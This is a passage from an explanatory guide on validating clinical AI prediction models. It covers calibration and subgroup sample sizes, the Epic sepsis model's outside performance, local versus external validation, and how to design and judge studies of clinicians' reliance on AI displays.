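Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are over 85, and the software gives them an average risk of 20%, the same as for the whole group. It therefore predicts 10 cases of pneumonia among them. If their true rate is 12%, also the same as for the whole group, there would be 6 cases on average, but by chance the count would fall anywhere from 2 to 10 about 95% of the time. The observed-to-expected ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0, and the software could look very inaccurate or perfectly accurate for these patients even though it overestimates their risk by the same amount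 as everyone else's.

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. The full sample has 120 pneumonias, enough to pass the lower limit. To get 100 pneumonias among patients over 85, the hospital would need about 830 patients of that age, which would take a full sample of nearly 17,000. Clinicians should therefore name in advance the few groups where they have reason to expect trouble, and the hospital may have to pool its data with others. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *From bedside to bench* that building a separate model for each group can make the predictions more uncertain, because the samples are smaller.

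### Accept, adjust or reject

The hospital can accept the software as it is if the calibration curve is close to the ideal line around the threshold, even if it is further from the line elsewhere. For example, treatment may be the same whether a patient's risk of dying is 60% or 80%.

If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are off, the hospital can adjust the probabilities. Changing only the intercept takes the least data, changing the slope as well takes more, and refitting the whole model takes the most. The hospital should then test the adjusted model on the next few hundred patients. The adjustment is fitted to the original 1,000, so the predicted total will match the actual total for those patients even if the adjustment doesn't work on new ones.

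If a hospital can't change a vendor's software, it could tell physicians to order a scan when the display shows 40% or more. This leads to the same decisions as the exact correction, but a physician who reads "40%" will still think the patient's risk is much higher than it is.

Shifting the model's probabilities cannot fix a poor ranking of patients. The hospital should reject the corrected model if its net benefit is no higher than that of scanning everyone, scanning no one, or following the physicians' current practice.

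### What calibration can't say about one patient

Two models can both pass every check above and still give the same patient very different risks. Take 400 invented patients, sorted by age and by a blood marker, with the number in each group who have the disease:

| | High marker | Low marker |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 45 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Younger | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

A model that uses only age gives every older patient a 30% risk of disease and every younger patient 10%. A model that uses only the marker gives 30% to everyone with a high marker and 10% to everyone else. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUC, but an older patient with a low marker gets 30% from the first and 10% from the second. A model that used both facts would give 15%, and a third fact would split the group again. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A patient belongs to many groups,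 each with its own rate of disease, so there is no single true risk for a model to find.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how large such disagreements can be. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in statistical method, in how the researchers defined measurements and filled in missing ones, and in whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. For each of the 594 combinations of these choices, the researchers trained one model on each of 100 random samples of patients.

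When only the random sample changed, the range containing 95% of the estimates for a patient averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the other choices changed too, the range still averaged 39 points with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99 points. At the 10% threshold that doctors often use for these tumours, an average of 11% of models led to a different decision from the majority, barely fewer than the 12% with 400 training patients. A larger dataset makes a particular model more stable, but it doesn't show which method to use or whose patients to train the model on.

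The models performed well on average, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but some may have been weak, so part of their disagreement may come from models that a careful team would have discarded. The 10,000 training patients were also synthetic, generated from a much smaller number of real ones. But every model used the same six patient characteristics, and the models would probably have disagreed more if the characteristics had differed between them.

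A range displayed around a probability, such as "72% (68–76%)", usually covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, which was the smallest part in this study. Barreñada and colleagues still consider using a model justified if it improves decisions across all patients, but they want clinicians to discuss the uncertainty with the patient and not base treatment on the number alone.

### The Epic sepsis model

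The best-known case of a model failing on outside patients is the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients. Only 12% of those alerts were right, and the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

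The main problem was the definition of the outcome, which is why the second step above needs a clinician. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict what clinicians have already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

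Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
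| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but its results still varied widely between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that its own threshold of 14 caught. The model was best at ranking patients by risk at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of alerts were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer.

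These figures may be too favourable. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't make reliable predictions for them. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and clinicians who saw an alert may have placed more of those orders. It is somewhat reassuring that the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

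### One outside test or repeated local ones

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the decisive test. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. Many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on biology, so they would question how a readmission model could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They want each hospital to test a model on past patients, then run it silently, tune it, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use.

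Van Calster and colleagues (2023) agree with much of this. They say that no model is ever finally validated, and they recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. But they want more external validation, because results from many places show how much a model's performance varies. They cite a model of COVID-19 deaths tested on 24 groups of patients. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, but could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89 in a new place. A hospital that knows this before buying the software knows that the displayed risks could be anywhere from about four times too high to about half the true figure. A local test would reveal the error at that hospital, but only after it had spent money and months on the software.

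De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, point out that a hospital needs to know whether the model works on its own patients, while manufacturers, insurers and regulators also want evidence that it works widely, which no single hospital can supply. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) similarly suggests matching the test to the planned use. Local and silent testing may be enough for a model that stays in one hospital, but a model meant for many hospitals needs testing across them.

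Unlike silent testing, repeated local testing can also mislead because staff who act on a model's predictions change the outcomes. Suppose a sepsis model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and early treatment prevents half of the 30 expected cases. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, as if the model had overestimated the risk. A hospital that automatically recalibrated the model would display about 15% for the next such patients, and staff might stop giving the treatment that had protected the earlier ones. Someone who knows how the ward responds to the model has to interpret each new result before anyone changes the probabilities.

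Small hospitals may not be able to do this work. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, found that rural sites often lack the staff, infrastructure and patient numbers to validate models. A clinic that X-rays 1,000 people a year, of whom 5% have pneumonia, would need two years to collect 100 cases. Such a clinic will have to rely mainly on tests at similar clinics, but it can check its own records for gross errors, such as half as many pneumonia cases as the software predicted.

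## Testing an uncertainty display with users of different expertise

A hospital can confirm that the pneumonia software's probabilities match outcomes among its patients and still not know whether staff will use them well. Suppose it is choosing between a screen that shows only a percentage and one that also gives the reason for any doubt, such as "base of left lung not visible". It could give emergency physicians and radiologists different screens, so it wants to know whether the reason helps emergency physicians more.

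### A study that could answer the question

The researchers should first measure how well each participant reads X-rays without AI, because job titles are a poor guide to this skill. Among the radiologists Yu and colleagues analysed, sensitivity without AI ranged from 20% to 93%, though some of that spread is due to chance. This test needs to use different X-rays from the main experiment to avoid regression to the mean.

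Even a test of 40 X-rays measures skill only roughly. Someone who gets 30 right could have a true accuracy from about 60% to 86%. A cut-off between "experts" and "novices" would misclassify many people, so it is better to analyse skill as a continuous score.

Participants should also say how sure they are of each answer. Martin found that radiologists' accuracy alone was only weakly related to how much they gained from AI (p = 0.052). The relationship was clearer once the analysis also included how well their confidence matched their accuracy (p = 0.005). It is also worth asking participants how skilled they think they are, since belief in one's own skill seemed to matter more than accuracy in Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment.

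The researchers then assign the screens at random within each profession. Two groups answer, see the AI's output and answer again. A third group answers twice without AI, because people sometimes change their minds for other reasons. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. In 33 of those cases the AI's recommendation was also right, so the clinicians were not following wrong advice.

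The test should show participants the software's real advice, including its real errors at their usual rate. If the software is right on 85% of X-rays, 3 in every 20 should come with wrong advice. The confidence percentages should also be the software's own, and researchers should check beforehand that higher percentages correspond to more accurate advice. If advice shown with 90% confidence is no more reliable than advice shown with 60%, participants who ignore the numbers are behaving sensibly.

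### A difference between two differences

Here are invented results for how often participants followed wrong advice:

| | Percentage only | Percentage and reason | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Radiologists | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The average reduction, 10 points, is the main effect of the new screen. The hospital is asking about the gap between the two reductions, 20 − 0 = 20 points, which statisticians call an interaction.

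Researchers often test each group separately and report an effect in one group but not the other. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) shows why this misleads. With AI, nine senior clinicians' confidence rose by 0.22 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.035), and seven junior clinicians' confidence rose by 0.69 (p = 0.073). Judging by the p-values alone, a reader would conclude that AI made only the seniors more confident, although the juniors' increase was about three times as large.

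### How many people an interaction takes

Suppose each person makes one yes-or-no decision and the rates are near 50%. The variance of each answer is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If *N* people are split equally between two screens, the variance of the difference between the screens is:

0.25 ÷ (*N* ÷ 2) + 0.25 ÷ (*N* ÷ 2) = 1 ÷ *N*

The standard error is the square root of this, 1 ÷ √*N*. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs an effect of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that four studies in five get that far. For a 20-point main effect:

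*N* = (2.8 ÷ 0.20)² = 196

An interaction compares four groups of *N* ÷ 4 people, and the random error in all four adds up. The variance is 4 × 0.25 ÷ (*N* ÷ 4) = 4 ÷ *N*, so the standard error is 2 ÷ √*N*, twice as large as before. For a 20-point interaction:

*N* = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.20)² = 784

Interactions are also usually smaller than main effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gets its figure of 16 by assuming that an interaction is half the size of the main effect. A 10-point interaction would take 3,136 people, which is 16 times 196.

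A study with 196 people would have about an 11% chance of detecting that 10-point interaction. The estimate would have to reach 28 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would be almost three times the true effect or more. The median study in Jackson and colleagues' review had 86 participants, so some of the conflicting results on expertise may have arisen this way.

Very large interactions are easier to find. In a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong risk estimates lowered accuracy by 32 points among early-stage residents and by 1 point among advanced residents. Twenty residents with 15 cases each were enough to show a gap that size.

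### Several cases per person

Having each person read many X-rays reduces the number of people, but not in proportion. A physician who follows wrong advice once is likelier to do it again, so 20 answers from one person tell us less than one answer from each of 20 people. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always responds the same way. For the 20-point interaction:

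people = 784 × [1 + (cases − 1) × correlation] ÷ cases

With a correlation of 0.1, which is only an assumption, the formula gives:

| Cases per person that count | People |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 3 | 314 |
| 9 | 157 |
| 20 | 114 |
| 100 | 86 |

The study needs at least 78 people in total, regardless of the number of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the minimum is 235, so a pilot study to estimate the correlation is worth running.

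Overreliance can be measured only on X-rays where the AI's advice is wrong. At a realistic error rate of 15%, a session of 20 X-rays includes three with wrong advice, and the study needs 314 participants. With 60 X-rays per session, nine have wrong advice and the study needs 157. Both figures are too low, because participants whose initial answer was already wrong can't show whether they would have given up a right one.

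Martin's analysis gives an idea of how much less information repeated observations provide than independent ones. It used 8,500 radiologist–patient pairs from 227 radiologists. Judging from the spread of the results and the reported standard error, those pairs provided about as much information about the effect of accuracy as 2,900 independent observations would have.

Researchers can also have each participant use both screens, on different X-rays. A person's general tendency to follow advice then cancels out, and with nine counted cases per person, the study would need about 78 people instead of 157. This calculation assumes that the new screen affects everyone within a profession equally and that using one screen doesn't affect how people use the other. The second assumption is doubtful here, because a physician who has learned from the reasons on one screen to check the base of the lung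 may keep checking it when using the other.

Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few X-rays. In Prinster and colleagues' trial, most of the benefit of boxes came from two of the eight images, and a different eight might have produced a different result. Few hospitals could recruit enough radiologists on their own, so a single hospital should probably test which screen works better overall and work with other hospitals to check any difference between professions.

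### Common faults and how to spot them

Some studies measure trust but not reliance, a fault that is easy to spot because all their outcomes are ratings. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that detects bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, and 3% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This suggests they would reject nearly every correction, but a survey can't show whether they do. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 lay people to imagine being patients, watch a technician perform a scan and say whether they would use that technician again. Their answers show what they intended to do, not what they would actually choose.

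Counting agreement with the AI as success is a harder mistake to notice. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants agreed with the AI on 84% of readings and junior residents on 81%. But when they disagreed with it, the consultants were right 45% of the time and the junior residents 33%. A study has this problem if it reports "acceptance" or "concordance" but not how often the AI was right.

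Even when a test reports accuracy, it should also report how many wrong answers users corrected and how many right answers they abandoned. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after they saw an AI's answers. They corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 right answers. Their average would have been the same if they had corrected 87 errors and abandoned no right answers.

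Confidence scores may have nothing to do with correctness, as in the experiments that assigned them at random. Words such as "simulated" or "assigned" in the methods are a warning, as is the lack of a calibration check. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) applied a formula to 6,689 old records and counted a low result as an override. It reports that clinicians overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with 70–79% confidence and 1.7% of those with 90–99%, although no clinician made these decisions. The formula gave 40% to 60% of its weight to the model's rating of its own confidence, so overrides were bound to fall as confidence rose.

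Some papers use seniority as a proxy for skill, reporting years of practice or rank but not each group's unaided accuracy. The middle ear study shows why this matters. When the AI contradicted them, professors rejected its advice 34% of the time and senior residents 16%. But there is no evidence that the professors were better at choosing when to reject it, since they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections, about the same proportion as the residents' 14 of 30.

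Testing with written cases can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one, because the decisions have no consequences. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, physicians read written cases and decided whether to recommend a conversation about future care. Before seeing any prediction, they recommended it in 82% of all cases and in 65% of those with a good prognosis. The predictions changed 1.3% of the recommendations. Recommending a conversation on paper takes no time, so physicians had little reason to be selective. The same predictions might change more decisions on a busy ward. When reading such a study, it helps to check whether decisions were nearly unanimous before participants saw the AI's output.

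### What to watch after release

Once the software is in use, the hospital should record the displayed probability, the clinician's decision and profession and, later, what the patient turned out to have. It can then calculate how often each profession overrides the software at each level of confidence. For yes-or-no answers, it can compare these rates with those of someone who always makes the right decision. If the software is calibrated, that person would override 5% of answers shown with 95% confidence and 40% of those shown with 60%.

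A high override rate can mean bad advice or tired staff. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts, and research linking alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure. The hospital should count unopened alerts separately, because staff neither accepted nor rejected them. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023.

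Override rates don't show whether the clinician or the AI was right, so specialists who don't know what either concluded should review the overridden cases and a random sample of the accepted ones. Reviewing only the overrides would miss cases where clinicians followed wrong advice.

Finally, the hospital should check over months whether people start using the display differently. One participant in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* worried that with daily use "the likelihood of questioning the model may decrease over time". The records should also include the software version, because updates may change the scores. *Is a score enough?* points out that if a system's scores keep changing, radiologists' sense of what a score means will lag behind.

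### Five years of lung clot detection

The best recent field studies examine how clinicians respond to flags and coloured warnings, not to displayed probabilities. The largest, by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, 62,915 of them after the AI arrived. The software showed only whether it had detected a clot, and highlighted the suspicious area.

The average rejection rate for flagged clots fell and then levelled off, but radiologists continued to differ widely:

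| Rejections of flagged clots | At the start | Year two | Year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30% | 12% | Roughly stable after year two |
| Those who rejected most that year (95th percentile) | 65% | 30% | 50% |

The researchers ranked the radiologists afresh each year, so the bottom row may describe different people each time. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. A rate of zero need not mean automatic acceptance, because the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and would have seen only about seven flags a year. Someone who rejected 12% of flags on average would have a 41% chance of rejecting none of the seven. At that volume, even a year of records provides little evidence about one radiologist's habits.

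Experience made no clear difference to how often radiologists accepted the AI's flags. Those at least 21 years out of medical school accepted 81%, compared with 87% for those 6 to 10 years out, a gap that could easily be due to chance. How often they opened the key image, which showed the AI's evidence, was more informative. Those who opened it for 8% of flags and those who opened it for 45% both accepted 81% of flags. The first group may have been ignoring the AI while the second was checking it, but the override rate alone would not distinguish them.

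Repeat scans provide little evidence about whether the radiologists were learning or deferring, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI missed, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on 54% of repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates were about the same before and after the AI was introduced.

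A comparison group makes changes over time easier to interpret. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians whose software marked possible mistakes green, yellow or red by severity. The share of visits in which the software's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. This suggests the first group learned to avoid the mistakes. But the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved lost some of this improvement toward the end.

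Hospitals that model how people's agreement with an AI changes over time should allow the rate of change to differ between people. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* proposes a model in which each reader starts at their own level of agreement but all change at the same rate, so it would not capture a reader who grew warier of the AI while colleagues came to accept it. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, general practitioners' agreement with eye-screening software rose unevenly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.2 to 0.48 across the whole group between 2019 and 2023, but one practitioner never got above 0.32 after the software arrived.

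### A checklist for someone else's study or product claim

1. Did users make decisions, or only rate their trust and confidence?
2. How often was the AI wrong, and what did users do in those cases?
3. Were the errors and confidence scores the AI's own, and did the scores match how often it was right?
4. Did the researchers measure each group's unaided accuracy, on separate cases?
5. Is there a group without the display, and one without AI?
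6. If the claim is that experts respond differently, did anyone test the difference between the groups directly, and with how many people and cases?
7. Did the decisions cost the users anything, such as time or a needless scan?
8. Does the vendor have override rates and patient outcomes from at least a year of real use, broken down by profession and confidence level?
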